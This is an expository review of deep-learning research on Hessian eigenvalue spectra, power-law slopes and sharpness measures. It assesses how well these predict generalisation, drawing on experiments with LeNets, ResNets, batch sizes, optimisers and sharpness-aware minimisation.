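The top eigenvalue therefore depends on both the slope and the cutoff eigenvalue λ_K. Slope and sharpness rise together when the models being compared have similar cutoff eigenvalues. The Yogi spectrum has the larger top eigenvalue as long as its 1,000th eigenvalue is less than 3.7 times smaller than the other network's, and the larger eigenvalue sum as long as it is less than 2.2 times smaller. If it is between 2.2 and 3.7 times smaller, the steeper Yogi spectrum is sharper by the top eigenvalue but flatter by the sum.

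A similar condition applies to a larger collection of models. With K = 1,000, raising the slope by 0.1 at a fixed cutoff eigenvalue roughly doubles the top eigenvalue. The slope and ln λ_1 therefore correlate positively across the collection if the cutoff eigenvalue falls, on average, by less than a factor of two for each 0.1 rise in slope, and negatively if it falls by more.

Some kinds of training come closer to fixing the top eigenvalue than to fixing the cutoff. As Meterez and colleagues note, Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 that gradient descent on the full training set typically raises λ_1 to about 2 divided by the learning rate and then keeps it there, a regime called the edge of stability. Two networks trained this way at the same learning rate have similar top eigenvalues, so if both spectra follow the power law, the steeper one has the smaller sum of eigenvalues. For optimisers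 like Yogi, the limit applies to the Hessian after the optimiser's rescaling, so the ordinary top eigenvalue can still vary.

Evidence from weight matrices suggests that the strength of the link between a steeper spectrum and larger top eigenvalues depends on which models one compares. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, studied about 150 image classifiers in groups of equal depth. They compared the density exponent α of the weight matrices with the size of the largest eigenvalues. The two were anti-correlated, strongly in some groups and weakly in others. Since a smaller α means a steeper fall with rank, steeper spectra tended to have larger top eigenvalues. These are eigenvalues of the weights, not of the Hessian, so the evidence is indirect.

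### The largest eigenvalues and the choice of K

The calculations so far use λ_K K^s, the top eigenvalue implied by the power law. The measured λ_1 differs from it because the ten or so largest eigenvalues are outliers that lie off the power-law line. Papyan found that the outliers and the bulk come largely from different components of the Hessian, so the two values could also vary separately.

The ten largest eigenvalues have little effect on the slope but a large effect on sharpness. In an exact power law with K = 1,000, they supply only about 5% of ŝ, but they make up about 40% of the sum of the eigenvalues at a slope of 1.009 and 57% at 1.198. Changing only those ten eigenvalues could therefore make a minimum much sharper while leaving ŝ almost unchanged.

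The comparison also depends on K, the number of eigenvalues in the fit. If two spectra with slopes of 1.009 and 1.198 have equal cutoff eigenvalues, their top eigenvalues differ by a factor of 2.1 at K = 50, the value Xie and colleagues used for ResNet-18. The factor is 3.7 at K = 1,000 and 5.2 at K = 6,000. Spectra with different slopes can cross only once, so assuming that two networks have similar cutoff eigenvalues is a different assumption at each K.

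If the spectrum bends, the choice of K can reverse the order of the slopes. For example, two hypothetical networks might both have a top eigenvalue of 100, but network A has a slope of 1.2 down to rank 50 and 0.8 after that, while network B has a slope of 0.9 and then 1.1.

| | ŝ at K = 50 | ŝ at K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1.13 | 0.82 |
| Network B | 0.85 | 1.09 |

Network A is steeper at K = 50 and B is steeper at K = 1,000, though their top eigenvalues are equal.

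Measured spectra do bend. At the two smaller batch sizes, Meterez and colleagues found a separate group of large eigenvalues ending around rank 8,192, the size of the model's vocabulary. A fit to the top 1,000 eigenvalues would cover only that group. Beyond it, the slope was about 0.65 for the full Hessian and 0.96 for the term from the first derivatives, so the slope also depends on which matrix is used.

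Calvo treats such exponents as "effective" values that hold over a limited range of ranks. A power law did not give the best fit to the top 100 gradient strengths in any of the 54 layers of a trained image classifier. A log-normal curve, whose slope changes steadily with rank, fitted best in 39 layers, and an exponential fitted best in the other 15. Calvo's slopes for the curvature of single layers, usually measured over 20 directions, range from about 1.6 to 3.9 in the layers the paper lists. These slopes are not comparable with the values near 1 for whole LeNets.

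### What evidence would establish the link

Researchers could check this condition by reporting the slope, the measured top eigenvalue, the trace and the cutoff eigenvalue for each trained network. Xie and colleagues write that the slope "closely correlates" with the top eigenvalue and the trace, and they support this with plots but no correlation coefficient. They also don't report the cutoff eigenvalues, so readers cannot tell whether the correlation comes from the networks having similar cutoffs.

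With all four numbers, one could compare how much ln λ_K and ŝ ln K vary across the networks. If ln λ_K varies much less, the power law explains why steeper spectra are sharper, and the remaining question is why training leaves λ_K so similar from one network to the next. If the two vary by similar amounts, the correlation between steepness and sharpness could easily disappear in another set of models. The comparison has to use the measured top eigenvalue, because the one implied by the fit is calculated from ŝ and would correlate with ŝ partly for that reason.

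A convincing test would also repeat the fit at several values of K and include networks whose spectra differ mainly in scale, such as copies of one network stopped at different training losses. If the slope barely changes among those copies while the top eigenvalue changes several-fold, it is not tracking sharpness there, even if it does across optimisers.

Tang and colleagues report that, in language models, the power-law structure of the Hessian spectrum predicts generalisation during training, while conventional sharpness measures are nearly useless for this. If this result is right, slope and sharpness must rank the training checkpoints differently, because two measures that ranked them identically would have the same rank correlation with test performance.

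## What did the first experiments on image classifiers show?

Xie and colleagues found that the slope varies with the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. They also report that, in LeNets, the slope rises and falls with the top eigenvalue and the trace. Their evidence on test performance is weaker because it comes from plots for one small network on two datasets, and some of their other results conflict with it.

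### What they trained

The experiments used LeNets, ResNet-18 and fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before. The image datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has photographs like CIFAR-10's but in 100 classes. The only dataset without images was Avila, which describes pages of a medieval bible by ten measurements, such as the upper margin and the spacing between lines. The task is to identify the copyist.

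Of the eleven optimisers, plain SGD and momentum SGD use one step size for all weights. Adam, AMSGrad, AdaBound, Yogi, RAdam and DiffGrad give each weight its own step size, based on its recent gradients. Adai and PNM, both from Xie's earlier work, change how momentum works. Lookahead runs another optimiser for a few steps, then moves the weights only part of the way to where that optimiser ended up.

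Training was otherwise much the same for all the optimisers, with batches of 128 images, the same weight decay (which steadily pulls the weights towards zero) and two tenfold cuts in the learning rate. However, Xie and colleagues chose the learning rate for SGD from six values between 0.0001 and 10, and left the adaptive methods at their default of 0.001. Some of the difference between SGD and the adaptive methods may therefore come from the tuning.

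### What the plots compare

The claim about test performance rests on two figures, one for LeNets on MNIST and one for LeNets on CIFAR-10. In the captions, Xie and colleagues call the slope an indicator of sharpness and a predictor of test performance. Two more figures, for the same network and datasets, relate the slope to the top eigenvalue and the trace. They published no such figures for ResNet-18, for the fully connected networks, or for LeNets on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100.

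The first experiments included no correlation coefficient for any of these relationships. Their tables contain slopes and fit statistics but no test accuracies, top eigenvalues or traces. Each setting has only one reported slope, with no repeats from different random seeds.

The tables list eleven slopes per dataset, one for each optimiser. If the plots use the same networks, each correlation is based on eleven points. With eleven points and no true relationship, a Kendall coefficient beyond ±0.49 occurs by chance about one time in twenty, so only a fairly strong correlation would be good evidence of a relationship.

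MNIST also makes it hard to rank networks by test accuracy. LeNets usually classify about 99% of its 10,000 test images correctly, so about 100 are wrong, and that number would vary by about 10 with a different random choice of test images. Optimisers that all train well may differ by no more than this, so a ranking of eleven such networks partly reflects noise. CIFAR-10 is the better test because LeNets make many more errors on it.

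### Slopes by optimiser

The slopes are as follows, sorted by the MNIST column. The last row gives the range of standard errors, from the formula ŝ/√K.

| Optimiser | LeNet, MNIST | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum SGD | 1.009 | 1.033 | 0.873 |
| Lookahead | 1.018 | 1.037 | 0.911 |
| Plain SGD | 1.094 | 1.069 | 0.838 |
| AdaBound | 1.106 | 1.110 | 0.971 |
| Adai | 1.122 | 1.090 | 0.845 |
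| RAdam | 1.125 | 1.363 | 1.259 |
| Adam | 1.145 | 1.241 | 0.950 |
| PNM | 1.181 | 1.098 | 0.884 |
| AMSGrad | 1.184 | 1.271 | 0.961 |
| Yogi | 1.198 | 1.241 | 1.092 |
| DiffGrad | 1.198 | 1.236 | 0.948 |
| Standard error | 0.03–0.04 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.12–0.18 |

On MNIST, the slope for momentum SGD is more than two standard errors below the slopes for eight of the ten other optimisers, all except Lookahead and plain SGD. Of the 55 pairs of optimisers, 17 differ in slope by more than two standard errors, and 15 of those involve momentum SGD or Lookahead.

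The CIFAR-10 slopes form two groups. Six optimisers have slopes between 1.033 and 1.110, and the other five (DiffGrad, Adam, Yogi, AMSGrad and RAdam) have slopes between 1.236 and 1.363. The slopes of any two optimisers from different groups differ by more than two standard errors. Within the groups, the only pairs that differ by this much include RAdam.

The steep group consists of adaptive methods with separate step sizes for each parameter. AdaBound is the only such method outside the group, because it gradually narrows the range of its step sizes until it behaves like SGD. On this dataset, the slope mostly separates SGD-like optimisers from Adam-like ones.

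Such a split alone can produce a correlation between slope and test error, because Adam-like optimisers often do worse than SGD on image classifiers. Suppose all five optimisers in the steep group had higher test error than all six in the other group, and slope and error were unrelated within each group. The 30 mixed pairs would all agree and the other 25 would cancel out on average, giving a Kendall coefficient of about 30/55, or 0.55. This exceeds the 0.49 threshold, but a yes-or-no label for "Adam-like" would predict test error just as well as the slope does. The slope adds information only if it also tracks test error within each group, and most of the slopes there are too close together to rank.

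For ResNet-18, no two optimisers give reliably different slopes. The largest gap, 0.421, is between plain SGD (0.838) and RAdam (1.259). It exceeds the 0.35 needed to separate two slopes near 0.87, but the standard error grows with the slope, so the gap is only 1.97 standard errors.

The order of the optimisers is still fairly stable between settings. Kendall's coefficient is about 0.57 between the two LeNet columns and about 0.66 between the two CIFAR-10 columns. RAdam moves the most, from the middle of the MNIST list to the top of both CIFAR-10 lists. This agreement suggests that the ResNet-18 slopes contain some signal, even though no single pair passes the test. It also suggests that the optimiser affects the shape of the spectrum in a repeatable way, though this is a weaker finding than a link with test performance.

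All these standard errors leave out variation between training runs, so they are a rough guide. A comparison between two tables may indicate how large that variation is. In one, a four-layer fully connected network trained on MNIST has a slope of 0.833. In the other, a four-layer linear network (one without activation functions) has a slope of 0.949 after the addition of ReLU, which the first network also uses. The slopes differ by 0.116, or nearly three standard errors. If the networks have the same layer widths, they are the same architecture, and the difference may reflect variation between runs. Xie and colleagues do not describe the linear network's widths, so the difference may come from the architecture instead.

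### Batch size

The clearest evidence that slope follows sharpness within a single optimiser comes from changing the batch size, the number of images the network processes before each update. Many researchers already believed that large batches lead to sharper minima and worse test results. Xie and colleagues trained LeNets on MNIST with momentum SGD at ten batch sizes. The test rejects the power law if the distance is above 0.043.

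| Batch size | Distance from the power law (d) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.009 | 1.009 |
| 512 | 0.008 | 1.119 |
| 640 | 0.013 | 1.194 |
| 768 | 0.278 | – |
| 1,024 | 0.129 | – |
| 8,192 | 0.240 | – |
| 16,384 | 0.249 | – |
| 32,768 | 0.201 | – |
| 50,000 | 0.139 | – |
| 60,000 | 0.094 | – |

They divide the series into three phases. For batches of up to 640 images, the power law holds and the slope rises. The slope rises by 2.3 standard errors from 128 to 512 and by 3.7 from 128 to 640, but the change from 512 to 640 is within the noise. They suggest that the power law may guarantee larger top eigenvalues for the larger batches. It does so only if the cutoff eigenvalues are similar, in which case the slopes at 128 and 640 imply top eigenvalues that differ by a factor of about 3.6.

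From 768 to 50,000 images, the power law fails, and the spectrum resembles that of a network with too few parameters to fit the data. At 60,000 images, the whole training set, the network trains badly and its spectrum looks like that of an untrained network. The distances are similar, at 0.094 for this network and 0.080 for a LeNet with random weights.

The number of updates probably explains the third phase. At 50 passes through the data, the default for MNIST, a network gets about 23,000 updates with batches of 128 but only 50 with batches of 60,000. If Xie and colleagues kept that default, the last network in the table was barely trained.

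The number of updates explains the second phase less well. Raising the batch size from 640 to 768 images removes only about a sixth of the updates, yet the distance jumps from 0.013 to 0.278, the highest in the series, then falls to 0.129 at 1,024. With one run per batch size, it is hard to tell whether the change is that abrupt or the run at 768 went wrong.

The power law also fails suddenly for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which makes it less likely that the earlier failure was a one-off. The slope is 0.873 at 128 images, 0.936 at 512, 0.929 at 1,024 and 0.944 at 1,152, a rise of about 0.07, or roughly half a standard error. The power law then fails at 1,280 and at every larger size tested (2,048, 4,096 and 16,384). The distances there are between 0.331 and 0.343, compared with 0.334 for an untrained ResNet-18. Xie and colleagues conclude that the second and third phases seem to merge for this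 network.

The ResNet-18 entry for a batch size of 512 gives a density exponent β of 2.146, which corresponds to a slope of 0.873, but the printed slope is 0.936. The printed slope is right, because the printed standard error of β, 0.151, requires a β of about 2.07 and hence a slope of about 0.936. The wrong β is identical to the one for a batch size of 128, so it is probably a copying mistake.

The breaks limit how useful the slope is. It has a reported value for three of the ten batch sizes on MNIST and four of the eight on CIFAR-10. One could not use the slope to predict how badly a batch size of 8,192 would hurt test performance.

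The slope that the formula still returns for a spectrum without a power law could also be misleading. Xie and colleagues write that trained networks without a power law usually have "a large number of similarly large Hessian eigenvalues" and generalise badly. If all 1,000 eigenvalues in a fit were equal, the slope would be zero, and the rule that a smaller slope means better test performance would rank that network best. The slope should therefore be interpreted only together with the result of the fit test.

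### Narrow networks, little data and wrong labels

The power law fails in several other settings. Across all their tables, Xie and colleagues report on 73 trained networks, counting each combination of architecture, dataset, optimiser and training setting once. The test rejects the power law for 20 of them. It does not reject the power law for any of the eleven optimisers at the standard settings, so the failures come from changes to batch size, network size, the amount of data and the labels.

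Whether a network passes the test depends on its depth and width. A one-layer network on MNIST fails, with a distance of 0.241. Two-layer networks fail with 10, 20 or 30 hidden units and pass with 50, 70 or 100, where the slopes are 0.879, 0.787 and 0.827 respectively. The 70-unit network passes narrowly, with a distance of 0.038, and would fail at the stricter, corrected threshold of about 0.035.

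A network with one hidden layer of 50 units has 39,760 parameters when trained on MNIST's 784-pixel images. That is fewer than the 60,000 training images, yet its spectrum still passes the test for a power law. This complicates Xie and colleagues' inference that a power law requires overparameterisation, meaning more parameters than the network needs to fit its training data.

The four-layer linear network, by contrast, has about 100,000 parameters if it has 100 units per hidden layer like the others, but its spectrum does not follow a power law (d = 0.122). A linear network of any depth can compute only what a one-layer linear network can. Adding ReLU or batch normalisation (rescaling the values inside the network for each batch) restores the power law. So what a network can compute seems to matter more than how many parameters it has.

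The law also fails when there is too little training data. A LeNet trained on 600 MNIST images has a distance of 0.205, and Xie and colleagues say its minimum has several sharp directions. With 800 images the distance is 0.040, which passes their threshold but not the stricter one. The fit is good with 1,000 or more images.

The power law did not fit the Hessian spectra of LeNets trained on MNIST with 40% or 80% of the training labels randomly changed to other labels. The distances were 0.180 and 0.157, and the fit failed on both the corrupted training data and the clean test data. With correct labels, the power law held on both the training and test data.

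They also trained a network on fully shuffled labels, so the images carried no information about the labels. Its spectrum had dozens of large outliers, followed by a stretch that looked like a power law. Its distance from a power law was 0.048, the smallest of the 20 failures. Such a network can do no better than guessing on the test set, about 10% correct, yet this one came closer to a power law than networks trained with 40% noise, which usually learn a good deal about the digits.

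Whether a spectrum follows a power law at all might therefore predict test performance separately from the slope, but only roughly. The one-layer network on MNIST fails the power-law test too, though a linear classifier usually gets about 92% of the test digits right.

### Checking the claim against the other tables

The settings that pass the test allow further checks because it is often clear which of two networks should do better on new data. Xie and colleagues did not report the test accuracies, so each check assumes that the network expected to do better did.

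More training data almost always improves test performance, so if a smaller slope meant better test performance, the slope should fall as the training set grows.

| Training images | Slope |
|---|---|
| 800 | 1.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.886 |
| 3,000 | 0.917 |
| 6,000 | 0.999 |
| 60,000 | 1.009 |

The slope rises with training-set size from 1,000 images onwards. The increase from 1,000 to 6,000 is about 2.7 standard errors, which makes it as well supported as most of the differences between optimisers. If test error falls at every step, Kendall's coefficient between slope and test error is −1 over the four largest sizes and −0.4 over all five. The slope for 60,000 images may not be comparable with the others, because it appears to come from the training data, while Xie and colleagues evaluated the networks with smaller training sets on the shared test data. Without it, the slope still rises across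 the three sizes from 1,000 images upwards.

The slope also ranks architectures in the wrong order on MNIST. The two-layer and four-layer fully connected networks have slopes of 0.827 and 0.833, about 0.18 below the LeNet's 1.009, a gap of more than four standard errors. LeNets reuse the same small filters across the whole image and usually make fewer errors on MNIST than fully connected networks of this size, so the network with the steepest spectrum probably performs best here.

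The comparison between datasets is inconclusive. ResNet-18 has a smaller slope on CIFAR-100 (0.770) than on CIFAR-10 (0.873), although it typically classifies well over 90% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly and far fewer of CIFAR-100's. The order is again wrong, but the difference is only 0.6 standard errors.

For LeNets trained with momentum SGD, the slopes are 1.009 on MNIST, 1.065 on Fashion-MNIST, 1.033 on CIFAR-10 and 1.101 on CIFAR-100. If accuracy falls across the datasets in that order, five of the six pairs fit the claim that a larger slope goes with lower accuracy, and the exception is Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, none of the six differences in slope quite reaches two standard errors.

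Oddly, the slope barely changed when Xie and colleagues computed the Hessian on a different dataset. For a LeNet trained on CIFAR-100, the slope was 1.101 on CIFAR-100 and 1.095 on CIFAR-10. The two datasets have different classes, and Xie and colleagues do not explain how they matched the labels. If they did not retrain the network, its loss on CIFAR-10 would be very high, and the slope would have stayed nearly the same despite the large difference in loss.

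The slope for Avila, 1.656, is the steepest in the paper, but it comes from 50 eigenvalues of a two-layer network and has a standard error of 0.23. The result supports a power law outside image data. It is not evidence about whether the slope predicts test performance, because the paper reports only one optimiser for Avila and no second setting to compare it with.

Xie and colleagues made their claim about optimisers, with the network and data held fixed. The comparisons above change the network or the data, and many measures that work within one setting fail between settings. Xie and colleagues' account of batch size stays within one network and dataset, and there the slope behaves as they say until the power law breaks down. The training-set series is harder to set aside as evidence against the claim, because the network, optimiser and task stay the same and only the number of images changes.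 A measure that ranks that series in reverse can't be used to tell whether collecting more data helped.

### Follow-up work

Two later papers extend these experiments, but both share authors with the first paper. Xie and colleagues studied stochastic gradients but did not test whether the Hessian slope predicts anything. Tang and colleagues extended the claim to language models.

Meterez and colleagues found that batch size did not change the slope far down the spectrum of their language models. This is the closest thing to an outside check of the batch-size result, but it does not directly contradict the rise in the LeNet slopes, because the LeNet fits cover only the top 1,000 eigenvalues.

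An independent repeat of the LeNet experiment would need little compute, because the network is small and each MNIST run takes 50 passes through the data. The repeat could train the network with ten random seeds per optimiser and report the test error next to each slope. This would show whether the order of the optimisers stays the same across seeds, and whether the slope predicts test error within the SGD-like and Adam-like groups.

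## When do the top eigenvalue and the trace go with test performance?

Sharper minima most reliably do worse on test data when the networks differ only in batch size. Networks that differ only in random seed have not shown this pattern so far, and the pattern can reverse across optimisers. Many researchers still state the link as a general rule. For example, Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026) state in *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* that flat minima tend to generalise well, but they do not test this.

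### Batch size

Much of the modern interest in sharpness goes back to an experiment in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016). Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues trained six classifiers with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set (5,000 images for CIFAR-10). They used the Adam optimiser, repeated each run from five random starting points and trained until the loss stopped improving.

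Hessian eigenvalues took too much computation, so "On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning: Generalization Gap and Sharp Minima" uses the highest loss found in a small box around the final weights. Each weight w can move by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1), and the paper reports the rise in loss as a percentage of one plus the original loss. For a small enough box, this value is related to the top eigenvalue.

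| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
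| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

The large-batch network was sharper and less accurate in all six cases. Average training accuracy was at least 98% throughout, so overfitting or underfitting the training set does not explain the difference. But the increase in sharpness poorly predicted the loss in accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness rose 167-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while in the shallow CIFAR-100 network, sharpness rose ninefold and accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

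Keskar and colleagues also started large-batch training from weights that small-batch training had reached. When the small-batch training lasted only a few passes, the final network was still sharp and inaccurate. When it lasted long enough, the final network was flatter and more accurate, so sharpness and accuracy again changed together.

An appendix to Keskar and colleagues' paper contains a counterexample to the link between sharpness and test performance. With heavy data augmentation, the deep large-batch networks reached 90.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 65.9% on CIFAR-100, against 89.8% and 63.1% for small batches, but their sharpness was still 469 and 271. The paper omits the small-batch sharpness values and says they were similar to the earlier ones. If so, the large-batch networks were roughly 50 and 20 times sharper but no less accurate. The small-batch accuracy on CIFAR-100 is almost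 identical to the figure without augmentation, so that comparison may contain a copying mistake.

Large batches also mean fewer updates, which could explain the loss in test performance. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), Hoffer and colleagues traced the loss to the number of updates in *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) and could remove it completely by adjusting that number. The survey also describes work by Goyal and colleagues, who trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, with batches of up to 8,192 images and lost no accuracy. They raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size and started training with a warm-up. A large batch therefore need not hurt test performance, though these results don't disprove the link between test performance and sharpness.

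The best recent evidence on batch size uses the top eigenvalue. Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and measured the generalisation gap as test loss minus training loss.

| Network | Batch size | Top eigenvalue | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 32 | 94 | 0.229 |
| ResNet-20 | 8,192 | 613 | 0.399 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-4 | 128 | 9.3 | 0.180 |
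| Wide-ResNet-28-4 | 8,192 | 19.0 | 0.306 |

The trace followed the same pattern in both networks. In the Wide-ResNet, the training losses were within about 12% of each other on average, so nearly all of the difference in the gap came from the test loss. But the comparison works only within a network. The ResNet-20 trained with batches of 32 is about five times sharper than the Wide-ResNet trained with batches of 8,192, yet it has the smaller gap.

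### Random seeds

Balsubramani also trained ResNet-20 with 20 different random seeds at one batch size and found no correlation between sharpness and the gap. How much this result counts against the link depends on the test's statistical power, meaning how strong a correlation must be for 20 runs to detect it.

With 20 runs, a Spearman coefficient is significant only if it is beyond about ±0.45. If the true correlation were 0.6, about 80% of experiments would pass that threshold, as Balsubramani reports. If it were 0.3, only about 25% would, by the same approximation. The experiment therefore makes a strong correlation unlikely, but it could easily have missed a weak one.

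Sharpness may fail to rank seeds because the seeds hardly differ in test performance. The gap varied by 2.5% of its mean from seed to seed, whereas raising the batch size from 32 to 8,192 increased it by 74%. Across seeds, the number of test errors had a standard deviation of 16 images out of 10,000, while a single network's count would vary by 26 images with a different random choice of test images.

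### Thousands of networks

Batch size may affect sharpness and test performance separately, so Jiang and colleagues varied seven settings, or hyperparameters: batch size, learning rate, weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), depth, width and optimiser. Three values of each gave 3⁷ = 2,187 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. With repeats and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks and compared over 40 measures.

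Their main score compares networks that differ in only one hyperparameter. For batch size, they computed Kendall's coefficient between the measure and the gap across the three networks that shared every other setting, then averaged it over all 729 combinations of the other six settings. They did the same for each of the other hyperparameters and averaged the seven results to get the overall score.

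Their two simplest sharpness measures record how far the weights can move, relative to the size of each weight, before the network gets 10% of its training examples wrong. One moves the weights in the worst direction found, and the other adds random noise. A network that tolerates less movement is sharper. The last column of the table gives the score of a rule of thumb that ignores the trained network, such as "smaller batches give a smaller gap".

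| Hyperparameter varied | Worst direction | Random noise | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Learning rate | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Weight decay | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| Batch size | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Optimiser | 0.30 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Width | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Dropout | 0.15 | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.32 | |

The worst-direction measure averaged 0.52, the best of the sharpness measures. Ignoring ties, this means it put about 76% of pairs in the right order. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points to the true gap and used the result as a measure, which scored 0.49.

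They also measured how much knowing which of two networks is sharper helps predict which has the larger gap, when up to two of their hyperparameters are already known. In the least favourable case, it removed about 5% of the uncertainty, so sharpness added a little information beyond the hyperparameters. This was the highest value for any sharpness measure, and about what the true gap would achieve with noise of five percentage points added.

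An average can hide a setting where a measure fails. A measure that orders every pair correctly in nine settings and incorrectly in the tenth has an average coefficient of 0.8, even though it does worse than chance in the tenth. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, therefore scored each measure by its worst setting. They trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), varied the width, depth, learning rate and training-set size, and tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs.

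No measure did better than a coin flip by this standard, because each one always predicted the wrong direction for some hyperparameter change. The test is severe, since a measure that fails for width could still be useful for choosing a batch size, so Dziugaite and colleagues also looked at one hyperparameter at a time. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of training-set size. All of them had difficulty with width and depth, though some measures based on random weight noise predicted well in a large share of those settings.

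The two projects seem to disagree about which measures work best when the learning rate varies. Dziugaite and colleagues found that measures based on the size of the weights did best. In Jiang and colleagues' networks, such measures scored between −0.72 and 0.24, far below the 0.76 for sharpness. The networks and the scoring both differ, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

### How far the weights move

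Jiang and colleagues measured sharpness with perturbations that cause 10% training error, not with Hessian eigenvalues. The top eigenvalue and the trace describe the loss very close to the minimum, while these perturbations go much further. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, tested whether this distance matters.

They computed the trace and the top eigenvalue after rescaling the Hessian by the size of each weight, then computed versions of both from large steps. For the trace, they added random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of half the weight's size, and averaged the rise in loss.

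They paired each sharpness measure with a measure of complexity, such as the overall size of the weights or of the network's outputs. If one network is both flatter and simpler than another, it should have the smaller gap. Their score is the percentage of such pairs for which the prediction is wrong, so guessing would give about 50%. These are the results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD, with and without batch normalisation:

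| Network | Trace and weight size | Large-step trace and weight size | Trace and output size | Large-step trace and output size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, with | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| VGG13, with | 13.4% | 6.0% | 8.2% | 2.8% |
| ResNet-18, without | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG13, without | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |

Without batch normalisation, the trace combined with weight size does no better than guessing, while the large-step version is wrong for only about 3% of pairs. The top eigenvalue gives similar results (33% and 59% without batch normalisation). Whether the trace or the top eigenvalue is used matters much less than how far the weights move. This counts against both Hessian measures, because the Hessian describes the best-performing version least well.

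The low percentages need some caution because the score leaves out every pair in which the two measures disagree, with one network flatter but more complex. They also depend heavily on output size. When Cheng and colleagues pooled four architectures, the trace was wrong for 4% of pairs when combined with output size and for 66% when combined with weight size. For a Wide-ResNet without batch normalisation, even the large-step trace with output size was wrong 31% of the time.

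### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Optimisers designed to find flat minima often improve test accuracy, and people sometimes cite this as proof that flatness causes good test performance. The best known of these is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020).

Each SAM step has three parts:

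1. Compute the gradient and move the weights uphill along it by a fixed distance ρ, the radius.
2. Compute the gradient at this new point.
3. Return to the original weights and take an ordinary step using the second gradient.

In a quadratic bowl with eigenvalues 9 and 1, the ordinary gradient at a point 0.1 from the minimum along the steep direction is 0.9. With ρ = 0.05, SAM uses the gradient at distance 0.15, which is 1.35. The increase is 0.45, or 9 × 0.05. Along the shallow direction it would be only 0.05, so SAM adds more to the gradient where the curvature is larger.

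Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, derived a limit on how sharp a minimum can be if SAM is to remain stable there:

λ_1 ≤ ∛(bΓ / (2ρη²))

Here b is the batch size, η the learning rate and Γ a bound on the size of the gradient. Doubling the radius lowers the limit by about a fifth. The proof assumes a squared loss, a network that fits its training data perfectly and weights that stay close to the minimum.

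To test this, they trained 900 networks on CIFAR-100, covering two architectures, five batch sizes, five learning rates and 18 radii. For each combination of architecture, batch size and learning rate, they computed Spearman's coefficient between the radius and the top eigenvalue. A larger radius does lead to a smaller top eigenvalue. All 50 coefficients were negative, and 49 were statistically significant. For ResNet-18 they ranged from −0.68 to −0.99.

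Deng and Pang pooled all the settings and correlated ∛(b/(2ρη²)), the part of the limit that the hyperparameters determine, with the best test accuracy during training. The coefficients were 0.905 for ResNet-18 and 0.907 for VGG-19. As printed, the sign is the opposite of what the flat-minima hypothesis predicts, because settings that allowed sharper minima tended to have higher accuracy. Deng and Pang present the result as support for a connection with generalisation and don't discuss the sign. A likely reason for the positive sign is that their grid included radii that were too large, since their plots show accuracy falling at those radii while the top eigenvalue keeps shrinking. They did not report the correlation between the measured top eigenvalue and test accuracy, which would have been the direct test.

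In the same paper, SAM with a suitable radius raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 79.9% to 81.1% and lowered the top eigenvalue from 291 to 167. But SAM changes the whole course of training, so something other than the lower eigenvalue could have caused the gain. As Deng and Pang note, Wen, Li and Ma showed in 2023 that reducing sharpness alone cannot account for SAM's benefits. Eigen-SAM, a variant that targets the top eigenvalue more directly, reached only 78.3% on the same task in its own paper, although the training set-up may have differed.

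Cheng and colleagues draw an analogy with weight decay, which often improves test performance by keeping the weights small. The size of the weights still doesn't reliably predict which network will do better, because rescaling the weights can change their size without changing the function the network computes. Similarly, SAM can be a good training method even if the top eigenvalue is a poor way to rank trained networks.

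### Where the link is dependable

The evidence linking the top eigenvalue and the trace to test performance is strongest for networks that share an architecture, a dataset and an optimiser, reach a similar training loss and differ in batch size. For these networks, the evidence comes from the top eigenvalue and the trace themselves. For the learning rate and weight decay, the large-scale evidence comes from measures that move the weights much further, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that it may not carry over to the Hessian.

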